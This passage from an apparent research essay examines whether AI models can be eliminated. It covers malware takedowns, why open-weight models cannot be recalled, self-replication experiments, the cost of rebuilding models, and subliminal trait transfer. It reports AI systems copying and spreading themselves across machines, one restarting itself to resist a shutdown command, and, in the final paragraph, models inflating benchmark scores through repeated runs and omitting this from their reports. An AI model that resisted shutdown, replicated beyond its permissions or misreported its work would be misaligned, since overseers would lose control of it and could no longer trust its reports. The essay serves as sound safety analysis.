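Sekoia also had no legal authority to alter strangers' computers, so it left the decision to national governments. Thirty-four countries asked for data on their infections, 22 showed interest in removing them and ten went ahead, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*. The campaign sent the removal command to 5,539 addresses, about 6% of those that made contact on a typical day. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct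 International Operation to Delete Malware* reports that American authorities needed nine warrants over about five months to remove the worm from roughly 4,258 computers and networks, whose owners typically didn't know about the infection.

Copies of the Retadup worm also survived a much larger clean-up. In 2019 French police took over the worm's control servers and used them to make it delete itself. This cleaned more than 850,000 devices, according to CNews' *Побежденный семь лет назад червь Retadup снова заражает устройства в России* (2026), but copies could remain on flash drives and offline computers. In 2024 somebody re-registered the worm's old domains and began using the surviving copies to deliver newer malicious software.

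The security company Kaspersky blocked the revived worm from infecting about 15,000 systems, according to The Hacker News' *Retadup Worm Resurfaces 7 Years After Takedown to Spread CoffeeLoader Malware* (2026). CNews describes the 15,000 as attempted attacks between January and September 2026. One computer can be attacked several times, so the number of machines may be smaller. Nobody has established whether Retadup's original author revived it. Someone who had no part in making a dormant AI model could similarly bring it back into use.

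AI models differ from worms in size, in how they spread and in why they survive. Conficker took up well under a megabyte and could run unnoticed on an old office computer. The 60 GB model from earlier sections is at least 60,000 times as large, and running it in secret would probably slow a computer so much that its owner investigated. A weight file also doesn't spread by itself, although researchers have tested whether AI agents can copy the models that run them. Unlike worms, which survive mostly by going unnoticed, published models survive because people want them.

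### Why nobody can recall a published model

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version, which it could do because GPT-4o ran only on servers it controlled. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with more than 3 million downloads a month. If testers found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could publish a better version but could not make anyone delete the old one. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards for General-Purpose AI Systems* (Gipiškis et al., 2024) calls this problem "non-decommissionability".

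Developers have already tried to withdraw models. In April 2024, a Microsoft team released WizardLM-2 and took it down within days because it had skipped a required safety test, but people who had downloaded the model put copies back online. When Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from its Hugging Face page that August, other users kept a mirror on the same site. Still, Casper and colleagues note that a model becomes much less accessible when companies stop offering it as a service, since many people will not go to the trouble of running it themselves.

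Nobody knows how many copies of a popular model exist. Download counts overstate the number because automated systems often fetch the same file repeatedly, and understate it because people also copy files privately. A rough count is enough to estimate how long the copies would last. Suppose people stopped making new copies and half of the existing ones disappeared every year. Three million copies would take about 21 years to fall to one, and 30,000 copies would take about 15, so being wrong by a factor of 100 changes the answer by less than seven years. A model that people found useful could last much longer, because they would go on copying it.

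Modified versions make a recall even harder. A website that blocked the original file by its checksum would miss fine-tuned and compressed versions. Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues. No one has a complete record of how these models are related, and Casper and colleagues list tracing models' origins among the field's unsolved technical problems.

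Some modified versions of a released model are more dangerous than the original. Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They also report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Licences offer little protection, because a developer often can't enforce them against somebody it can't identify or take to court. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for military purposes in China even though the licence forbade it.

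Developers therefore have to do most of their safety work before they release a model's weights. They can first offer the model through a service they control and watch how people use it. They can also filter dangerous material out of the training data, which leaves less harmful knowledge for later users to unlock. One such filter took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, but it also removed many harmless documents. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering has substantially reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology in some studies, but one attempt to apply it to gpt-oss failed. Filtering seems to work better for whole fields of technical knowledge than for general tendencies, such as a willingness to help with harmful requests.

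### When companies depend on a model

Owners may be reluctant to delete a model even when they could easily do so. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026), the report warns that removing these models later would take years. It names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the users, and says companies choose the models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good at their work. The chairs want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

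The chairs' warning of "years" is believable, although it is a prediction rather than a measurement and they have a political case to make. A company that has fine-tuned a model and built products around it has to find a replacement, repeat the fine-tuning and check that everything still works. The companies in the report are also the easy cases, because the government knows who they are and their lawyers will tell them to comply. Conficker's hosts were hard to clean because nobody was responsible for them. A widely used model would have plenty of responsible owners, but many would have a financial reason to ask for more time.

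The chairs are worried about reliance on China, and their answer includes building up American open models. This could solve that problem, but it wouldn't make models any easier to recall. If an American open-weight model later turned out to be dangerous, companies would have just as much work to replace it, and copies held elsewhere would be just as far out of reach.

### Do old models become harmless?

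A released model may stop mattering even if nobody can withdraw it. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for most of 2019, partly for fear that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It is now free to download and so weak by current standards that hardly anyone worries about it. People also switch to newer models quickly. Özcan and colleagues found that five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models in July 2025 were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. Defenders get newer models too, and can use them to find and fix the weaknesses that an old model might exploit.

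However, old models become cheaper to run. At 4 bits per weight, gpt-oss-120b takes up about 60 GB, more memory than most home computers have. If the price of suitable hardware halved every three years, for example, a machine that costs $8,000 today would cost $1,000 in nine years. Better software can also run the same model faster on the same chips. A model that only companies and enthusiasts can run at release may eventually run on a cheap laptop, so the number of people able to misuse it can grow even though the file never changes.

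Cheaper hardware also makes newer models easier to run, and most people would prefer those. An old model therefore adds to the danger mainly if people can use it for something that safeguards block in newer models of similar ability, or if the newer models are harder to get. This could happen if developers found safeguards that were hard to remove or governments restricted the release of later models. The last capable model released before such a change might stay in demand for a long time.

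Better defences help more against some kinds of harm than others. A fix for the flaw that Conficker exploited was available before the worm appeared, but in October 2017, nine years later, Trend Micro still recorded more than 60,000 detections involving that flaw. Similarly, an old model that was good at breaking into computers might be useless against a well-run bank but still work against a hospital with outdated machines. Newer AI models do not by themselves make an old model's advice on biological weapons less useful. A model that could help somebody make a dangerous pathogen in 2026 could probably still do so in 2046, and the danger would fall only if people had by then put in place the vaccines, screening and ventilation to stop an outbreak.

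## Experiments on AI systems copying themselves

An AI system that could install itself on new machines might last without the demand that preserves published models or the neglect that preserves old worms. It would not need its developer's code, servers or consent, because each new copy would include its own weights, inference code and agent software. It could also replace lost copies, which made nearly all the difference to survival in the earlier five-copy illustration.

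Conficker replaced lost copies too, but it could only use the methods its makers had built in. A language model might find new ones as software changed. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, in an early report from the Alignment Research Center, named this combination "autonomous replication and adaptation". It requires four abilities:

- obtaining computing power, by renting machines or taking over other people's;
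- moving the weights to the new machine;
- starting a working copy there, which means installing the software and getting the model to respond;
- staying in operation for a long time despite clean-ups, broken hardware and changing software.

The second is easy for an open-weight model but harder for a private one, whose weights are on guarded servers. The fourth matters most for long-term persistence, and researchers have tested it least.

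### Testing the abilities separately

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published *RepliBench*, a set of tests covering all four abilities. Black, Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on its 86 tasks, which are grouped into 20 families. The models could rent cloud computers and copy weights out of lightly protected systems. They struggled to pass the identity checks that financial companies use and to set up copies that would keep running reliably.

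The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine of the 20 in their hardest versions. This measure is generous, because a model that succeeds on only 7% of independent tries has about an even chance of at least one success in ten. A real system might also get many tries, but each failure could alert somebody.

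According to AISI's *RepliBench* summary, a model that can't do all of these tasks probably can't replicate by itself, but passing every task would not prove that it could. The scores may understate the models' abilities, because some models noticed they were in a simulation and refused to continue.

### Making complete copies

In March 2025, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole process of self-copying in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They connected 32 models to simple agent software and told each system to make a running copy of itself in a new container, a sealed-off part of a computer that behaves like a separate machine. Each system had ten tries, with a time limit of 40 minutes for smaller models and two hours for larger ones. A try counted as a success only if the copy answered a message.

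Eleven of the 32 systems copied themselves at least once in ten tries. Two succeeded seven times. Another, which has about 14 billion parameters and is small enough to run on a good home computer, succeeded three times. With only ten tries, a system that failed every time could still have a true success rate of up to about 26%.

The researchers gave the systems the credentials for the new container, which was on the same physical server as the original. The experiment therefore tested the systems' ability to move and start a copy much more than their ability to obtain computing power. In one extra run, Pan and colleagues told a system to stop anyone from killing its program, and it restarted itself when they tried. This run provides only a little evidence about persistence because it tested the system against one simple command.

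Palisade Research, an AI safety group, made the task harder in May 2026. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), the models had to gain control of the new machine themselves, through a weakness that the researchers had planted, then install a complete copy that could respond to requests.

| Model doing the work | Model it installed | Successes, excluding refusals |
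|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) |

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so their results measure skill at installing a model rather than self-replication. The success rates exclude refusals, which were common for some models. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs, and its success rate falls to 7% if refusals count as failures. Refusals offer little lasting protection in an open-weight model because fine-tuning can remove them.

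In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B was given a single instruction and copied itself along a chain of four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers stopped the experiment. Chains were less reliable in the laboratory, where Qwen3.5-122B succeeded 19% of the time at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. At those rates, a system with one try at each step would complete all three about 0.1% of the time. The lower rates at later steps may only mean that those machines were harder targets, since they had different weaknesses and the weights don't deteriorate from one copy to the next.

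*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues at the University of Toronto and elsewhere, describes a worm that used an open-weight model to plan its attacks. The researchers ran it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines, for seven days each time. It spread to an average of 20.4 machines, and the longest line of copies reached seven generations. When one copy failed to get into a machine, others could try again with a different plan, so the worm didn't have to succeed on the first try.

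The researchers had written tools in advance to help the worm with installation. In the main runs, a shared pool of processors ran the language model, so the copies did not have to set up their own. The researchers tested that step separately, and it worked in 22 of 32 attempts.

### Cheap household devices

Most of these experiments used powerful graphics processors, which are expensive and fairly rare. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published a study of whether AI systems could spread without such hardware. According to the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, the researchers bought 15 unbranded Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split a 26-billion-parameter model across them. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (fragments of text) a second, so a 500-token answer would take about 21 minutes.

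Anthropic tested whether AI models could spread across eight simulated Android devices that it had deliberately left open. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. It was far too large to run on the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device it reached. None of the other open-weight models in the test could complete the process without GLM-5.2's help. If somebody had switched off the GLM-5.2 server, the copies of Llama would probably have kept running but stopped spreading.

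Small models did better at single steps. One with nine billion parameters got itself running on eight of nine kinds of hardware. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports that its success rate at this step rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% when each generation left notes for the next. Such notes might help a system persist by letting it learn from earlier failures and cope better with unfamiliar machines, even though its weights never change.

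Anthropic expects models with about 30 billion parameters to be able to copy themselves by the end of 2026, as The Straits Times reports in *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. The forecast extrapolates from a measure of general ability, so it is only indirect evidence about replication.

Even a capable small model would spread slowly on such devices. Anthropic estimates that setting up a new copy on the TV boxes would take 28 to 51 hours for the nine-billion-parameter model and 71 to 150 hours for the larger one. A model split across 15 boxes would also be fragile. If each box had a 1% chance of being unplugged each day, there would be only about a 40% chance that all 15 stayed on for six days, so the system would have to keep finding replacements to finish setting up.

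Two million infected devices, about as many as a large criminal network has controlled, could run roughly 133,000 copies of the larger model, but their combined output would only match that of about 40 high-end data-centre processors. Tom's Hardware finds the threat unimpressive and calculates that a single agent would need 6,300 years to infect two million devices, but the copies would share the work. If their number doubled every five days and nobody removed any, one copy would become 133,000 in about 85 days. Such a network could be hard to remove even if it had too little computing power to do much harm.

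### What the tests leave out

The experiments cover the four abilities very unevenly.

| Study | Computing power | Moving the weights | Starting a copy | Staying in operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and colleagues | Mostly successful, except for identity checks | Successful against simple security | Mixed | Weak |
| Pan and colleagues | Researchers supplied it | Successful | 11 of 32 systems | One run against a shutdown command |
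| Air and colleagues | Prepared machines | Successful | Up to 33% for models copying themselves | Not tested |
| Guan and colleagues | Prepared machines | Successful in a separate test | 20.4 of 33 machines on average | Seven days without active defenders |
| Anthropic | Prepared devices | A large model placed a small one | At least seven of eight devices | Not tested |

The researchers had planted a weakness in every machine that the Palisade and Toronto systems had to take over. The Palisade models were also given their target. On the internet, a system would have to search for machines that were both vulnerable and powerful enough, and Air and colleagues consider this search the most likely bottleneck. The test networks also had no security staff and little or none of the software that companies use to detect intruders.

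The researchers also told the systems to replicate. Air and colleagues cite AISI's finding that no model had tried to do so spontaneously in its evaluations. This is reassuring about accidental replication, but it matters less once somebody has given the instruction. In the four-machine chain, each copy passed the original prompt to the next, so the system needed no further instructions. A person could start such a system once and then lose interest, as Conficker's makers did.

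### Why experts disagree

Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, compared many of the test environments to "soft jelly". In comments that Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* takes from The Guardian, O'Reilly says the Palisade research has value, but the results might look much less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using AI agents to automate familiar attacks than about an AI system escaping by itself.

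Michael Bailey, who studies computer worms at Georgia Tech, expects self-replicating models to appear eventually but disputes that Anthropic has shown one. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bailey argues that a real system would more likely put a small program on each device that takes instructions from elsewhere. If so, defenders might be able to cut the devices off from those instructions, as the Conficker Working Group did. Bailey thinks the best protection is still ordinary security, such as updates and good passwords.

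Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, thinks the world is quickly approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI system because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. In *Import AI 467* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark interprets the Toronto results as a sign that some AI agents may come to sustain themselves on other people's computers, beyond human control. He suggests that people may need to release defensive agents to fight them. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices*, Anthropic's report takes a similar view and advises preparing for a world in which replicators are "here to stay". Chris Canal, whose company evaluates AI models, would have expected serious danger from small models around the summer of 2027, slightly later than Anthropic does.

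Much of this disagreement is about which machines a system would find. O'Reilly is right that a well-monitored company is a much harder target than a test network, but Conficker survived on machines that nobody monitored. Those were old office computers, which could not run a capable model. Servers with graphics processors can, but they are scarcer and more likely to be monitored. Few machines now are likely to be both badly defended and powerful enough to run a capable model. That could change quickly if small models keep improving. In Palisade's tests, a 27-billion-parameter model already replicated more reliably than an older one more than four times its size.

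### Survival over months and years

Copying is only half of persistence, because defenders will be removing copies at the same time. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper on AI systems that could sustain themselves, gives a simple condition for survival:

rate of making new copies > rate of removing them

If each copy makes another every five days on average, and defenders remove copies after an average of ten days, the number of copies grows by about 10% a day and doubles each week. If defenders instead remove copies after an average of four days, the number shrinks by about 5% a day, and 1,000 copies fall to one in about 20 weeks. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, but the owner of an infected TV box might never notice. The average removal time can therefore mislead, because a few neglected machines could keep copies going for years, as they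 did with Conficker.

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) noted that losing control of an AI system would require it to combine several abilities in sequence, over long periods and in real-world environments. The report judged this to be "beyond current systems". Part of that judgement is now out of date. In later tests, the Palisade and Toronto systems combined several abilities in sequence, and the Toronto worm kept going for a week. Both companies whose private models Palisade tested have since released stronger ones. But the tests did not take place in real-world environments with active defenders, and a week is not long for an ordinary worm. In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treated replication as one of several precursors to track when assessing the risk of losing control.

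Nobody has shown that a self-replicating AI system can survive for months or years. It would have to withstand repeated clean-ups, replace copies as their hardware wore out, and keep up with software that changed after its training ended. There is some evidence that a model can keep up with such changes over short periods. The Toronto worm used public notices to exploit three weaknesses disclosed after its model's training data ended, but those notices were only weeks or months newer than the model. The software of 2040 might be much harder for a model from 2026 to deal with, especially if it could no longer download the programs it relied on.

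Researchers could measure survival on an isolated network by removing copies, breaking machines and updating software at realistic rates, and counting the remaining copies each week. A convincing test would need a system designed to resist removal, which would be dangerous to build. Guan and colleagues deliberately left out features that would have made their worm harder to detect. Their seven-day runs are the longest of these tests, but researchers needed more than five years of records to show how slowly Conficker was disappearing.

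## Experiments and cost data on rebuilding a lost model

Once every copy of a model is gone, it can do no more harm unless someone rebuilds it. They could train a new model on text that the old one wrote, follow published training methods, or reinvent the methods. Any of these could produce an equally dangerous system, though none would recover the original weights.

### Training on the old model's answers

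Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). It works best while the teacher is still running, because the developer can record the probability the teacher assigned to every possible next word and can ask it new questions wherever the student is weak. After a full deletion, only saved text is left, such as chat logs or answers people posted online. This text contains the teacher's words but not the probabilities of the alternatives, so the student learns less from each example.

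A smaller model trained on a larger model's outputs can come close to the larger model on skills that the training examples cover well. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its reasoning model R1. A model with 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth of R1's size, scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition for American high-school students, compared with R1's 79.8%, and 62.1% on graduate-level science questions, compared with R1's 71.5%. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on the mathematics competition and 33.8% on the science questions.

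The 32-billion-parameter student was already a finished model, trained on about 18 trillion tokens, before it learned from R1's outputs. If DeepSeek's 800,000 examples averaged 5,000 tokens each, they totaled 4 billion tokens, or about 0.02% of the size of the original training data. Saved outputs may therefore be enough to add a lost skill to a general model that still exists, but they are probably far too few to train a capable model from scratch.

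A student model can also seem closer to its teacher than it is. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters at first thought the imitations were about as good as ChatGPT. More targeted tests showed that the imitations had picked up ChatGPT's style but improved little or not at all on tasks the examples rarely covered. Training a student on a lost model's surviving text would therefore restore dangerous skills only if the text contained plenty of examples of them. If the lost model's owner had blocked harmful requests, the logged replies to those requests might be mostly refusals, and a student trained on them would learn to refuse.

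Researchers have also recovered a small part of a model's weights from its outputs. In 2024, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. Their method requires sending carefully chosen queries to a running model, so it can't be used on a deleted one.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A model's saved outputs can pass on traits that are not visible in them. Cloud, Le and colleagues found this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, then had it write something unrelated, such as continuations of the sequence "845, 778, 982". They trained a student model on those numbers alone. When the animal was an owl, the student named it as its favourite in about 60% of answers, up from 12%. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the experiment and reports that a student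 whose teacher loved cats gave replies such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

Harmful tendencies spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues took a teacher model that had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code, and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its output. A student model trained on the filtered output still gave harmful answers to about 10% of ordinary questions.

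Traits generally passed only between models that started from the same weights. When two models share starting weights, a given weight does the same job in both. Training the student to match the teacher's numbers then moves the same weights in the same direction as the teacher's own training did, and the student picks up the preference for owls. In a student with a different starting point, those weights do something else. Cloud and colleagues proved a simplified version of this. If the teacher is a small step away from the shared starting point, a small enough training step on any of its outputs can't move the student in the opposite direction.

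This condition matters a great deal for lost models. If somebody fine-tunes a popular open-weight model until it becomes dangerous and then deletes the result, the original model is still on thousands of computers. Anyone who trains that original on the deleted version's writings might bring back some of the deleted version's tendencies without knowing they were there. If a company built the dangerous model from scratch and destroyed its starting weights too, a model trained on its writings should learn only what it can from their visible content.

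It's uncertain how widely subliminal learning occurs. Researchers have seen it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and in at least two small open-weight models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. If that's right, people could largely avoid it by training all the weights. But the paper concentrates on open-weight models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the explanation may not cover the OpenAI results.

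### Retraining GPT-2

The best cost data on rebuilding a model from published methods are for GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has repeatedly tried to match the model for less money. OpenAI never released GPT-2's training data, so Karpathy had to use other data, as someone rebuilding a lost model might.

In May 2024, Karpathy retrained the smallest version of GPT-2, about a twelfth the size of the largest, in 90 minutes for $20 (Willison 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*). The table shows how the cost of matching the largest version has changed.

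| Date | Training time | Hardware | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 168 hours | 32 Google TPU v3 chips | $43,000 |
| October 2025 | 12 hours | 8 Nvidia H100 chips | $290 |
| 29 January 2026 | 3.04 hours | 8 Nvidia H100 chips | $73 |
| 4 March 2026 | 2.02 hours | 8 Nvidia H100 chips | $48 |
| 14 March 2026 | 1.65 hours | 8 Nvidia H100 chips | $40 |

The 2019 and January 2026 figures come from Karpathy's *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (2026). The October cost is calculated from Willison's figures of 12 hours at $24 an hour. The first March record comes from the project's own description, *nanochat*. The last time listed is less certain because it comes from RepoPilot, a site that summarises code repositories.

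Karpathy counts a new model as equivalent if it beats GPT-2's score on CORE, a combined measure of 22 benchmarks. The $48 model scored 0.2571, barely above GPT-2's 0.2565. But the new model has a different design and was trained on different text, so it could do better than GPT-2 on some benchmarks and worse on others. CORE also does not measure abilities that none of the benchmarks test.

The cost fell about 600-fold between 2019 and January 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Karpathy credits better chips, software, training methods and data, and thinks further savings are likely. The October model cost six times as much as the early March model, but this difference probably reflects a new project catching up with known techniques more than the pace of the whole field. Many of the improvements came from an earlier community project with a similar goal.

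These prices cover only the final training run, not the experiments, many of them failures, that found the right settings. Karpathy also found that a setting tuned on a small model did not carry over to a larger one. Lessons like this often go unrecorded, but Karpathy wrote this one down and published about 1,000 lines of code with the commands to run them. An outsider can now rebuild a GPT-2-class model in an afternoon, but only because someone else has already found the settings and written the code.

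### From GPT-2 to a modern model

The $48 reproduction of GPT-2 takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many with far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, which reports a post by Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer. At the same price per operation, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $120 million.

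That price should fall as training methods improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly. They first used 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then described each model with a simple equation:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra computing power helps, and b measures the quality of the training methods and data. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, while k averaged 0.168. The computing power needed to reach a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of about six each year (exp(0.297 / 0.168)).

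Ho and colleagues' estimate ranges from no fall to a 50-fold fall. The range is this wide mostly because they had to estimate k from only three families of Meta's Llama models. The Llama 2 models implied a fourfold fall and the Llama 3.1 models a 20-fold fall.

Suppose a training run costs $100 million today and the price of computing power stays the same. The table shows what it would cost to reach the same capability later. The GPT-2 rate already includes cheaper hardware.

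| Yearly fall in cost | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold, as for GPT-2 | $1 million | $10,000 |
| Sixfold, as Ho and colleagues estimate | $13,000 | $1.65 |

A group with $1 million could afford the run after about two and a half years at the faster rate, or about five at the slower one. Full deletion would keep the model from such a group for roughly that long, unless the group found another copy or an equally good model.

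The sixfold yearly fall in cost must slow at some point, because otherwise training a leading 2026 model would cost $1.65 in 2036. It may already be slower for weak models. Ho and colleagues note that new methods could save proportionally more on large training runs than on small ones, which might explain part of the gap between their estimate and the GPT-2 record, but they had too little data to check.

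The trend also depends on spending that might not last. Companies have found better methods while spending growing sums on computing power. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If that spending stopped, improvements would probably come more slowly.

Cheap training runs also often rely on other models. One dataset that Karpathy used, FineWeb-Edu, contains web pages chosen by a filter trained on ratings from a much larger Llama model. The $73 doesn't include the cost of training Llama. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate to avoid this sort of hidden subsidy. A rebuild that relies on larger models is easy while they are available, but much harder if they have all disappeared, as they might after a collapse.

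Published methods may also leave out the most important part of training. A language model learns to predict text before it learns to write code or use tools, and its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts. Kaplan's post showed almost the same loss for three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, but their scores on a general index of ability rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 but scored only 137, against 149 for o3. Kaplan attributes differences like these to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes. Somebody who could reproduce only the text-prediction stage would get a much weaker model, and companies rarely publish the tasks they use for reinforcement learning.

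### Cheaper to run

The cost of using a finished model is falling too. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell much faster than that average, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months, a 750-fold drop.

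Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which the cost of getting a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only about threefold a year on another. It also cites an earlier Epoch AI analysis that found costs falling 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

Developers pay for training once and for running the model every time somebody uses it, so a 13-fold fall in running costs doesn't imply an equal fall in training costs. They can even cut running costs by spending more on training, for example by training a small model for longer until it matches a larger one. After a full deletion, somebody would have to pay for the training before anyone could benefit from low running costs.

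Open models make it easier to replace a lost model with something else. The best ones that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less on several measures, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. If that continues, a person who wanted the general abilities of a deleted model could wait a year and download a different one for free. This would not work for an ability that developers had kept out of open models, such as detailed knowledge of dangerous biology.

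### Rediscovering a training method

If the methods disappeared along with the model, somebody would have to reinvent them. Epoch AI has tested whether AI systems could reinvent a training technique that human researchers had published too recently for the systems to know about. In this technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method and 3,000 GPU-hours each, worth about $9,000 at the rental price Karpathy paid. The models had no internet access and had to come up with a better method.

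Given the same training time, Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, and Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's figure rises to 35% if the comparison ignores how much its method slowed training. Even Sol's gain seems to have come from copying older methods it had access to.

Knowing the original method, SDPO, helped less than one might expect. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the full text of the paper, but no model matched the original result. Even a capable reader may therefore be unable to make a technique work from a paper that describes it correctly.

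Two other tests suggest the same thing. In one, agents worked on the research questions behind two unpublished papers, and the papers' original authors rejected both results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* attributes this to limitations such as a lack of creativity and judgement. In the other, the AI company Prime Intellect ran a contest in which models tried to speed up model training without internet access. It saw no fundamentally new method, although some models chose and ran experiments much better than others.

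In all of these tests, AI systems worked alone, on budgets that would be small for a large company. AI seems to help much more when it works alongside people. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause, and its best guess was that AI was responsible, as Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

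Human researchers also often rediscover one another's results. Ho and colleagues found that the ten most capable models, from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of each other on their capability scale. The best models were improving by 0.55 units a year, so this gap represented roughly four months of progress. If one of those companies had deleted its best model and all its notes, a rival would probably have matched the model's abilities before the end of the year. The companies aren't fully independent, because they read the same papers and hire one another's staff. A society that had lost the papers and the staff would take much longer to rebuild the model's abilities.

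### Would it behave the same way?

Most of this evidence is about what a rebuilt model can do, but the rebuilt model's tendencies might not match the original's. In 2020 McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned Google's language model BERT 100 times on the same data, changing only the random elements of the process. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. The researchers then tested each version on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%.

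BERT is a small, old model, and getting sentences backwards is very different from having dangerous goals. Still, those 100 versions had the same starting weights and data, whereas a rebuilt model would probably share neither with the original. A rebuild could easily restore a lost model's ability to break into computers without its tendency to do so unprompted. It could also produce a more dangerous model, especially if the people rebuilding it skipped the safety training.

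Some bad tendencies seem likely to return because the same pressures produce them. In Epoch AI's test, Sol and Fable 5, which came from rival companies, both ran into trouble and cheated in the same way, by repeating almost identical training runs until random variation made a useless method look better. Both recognised that this would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out.

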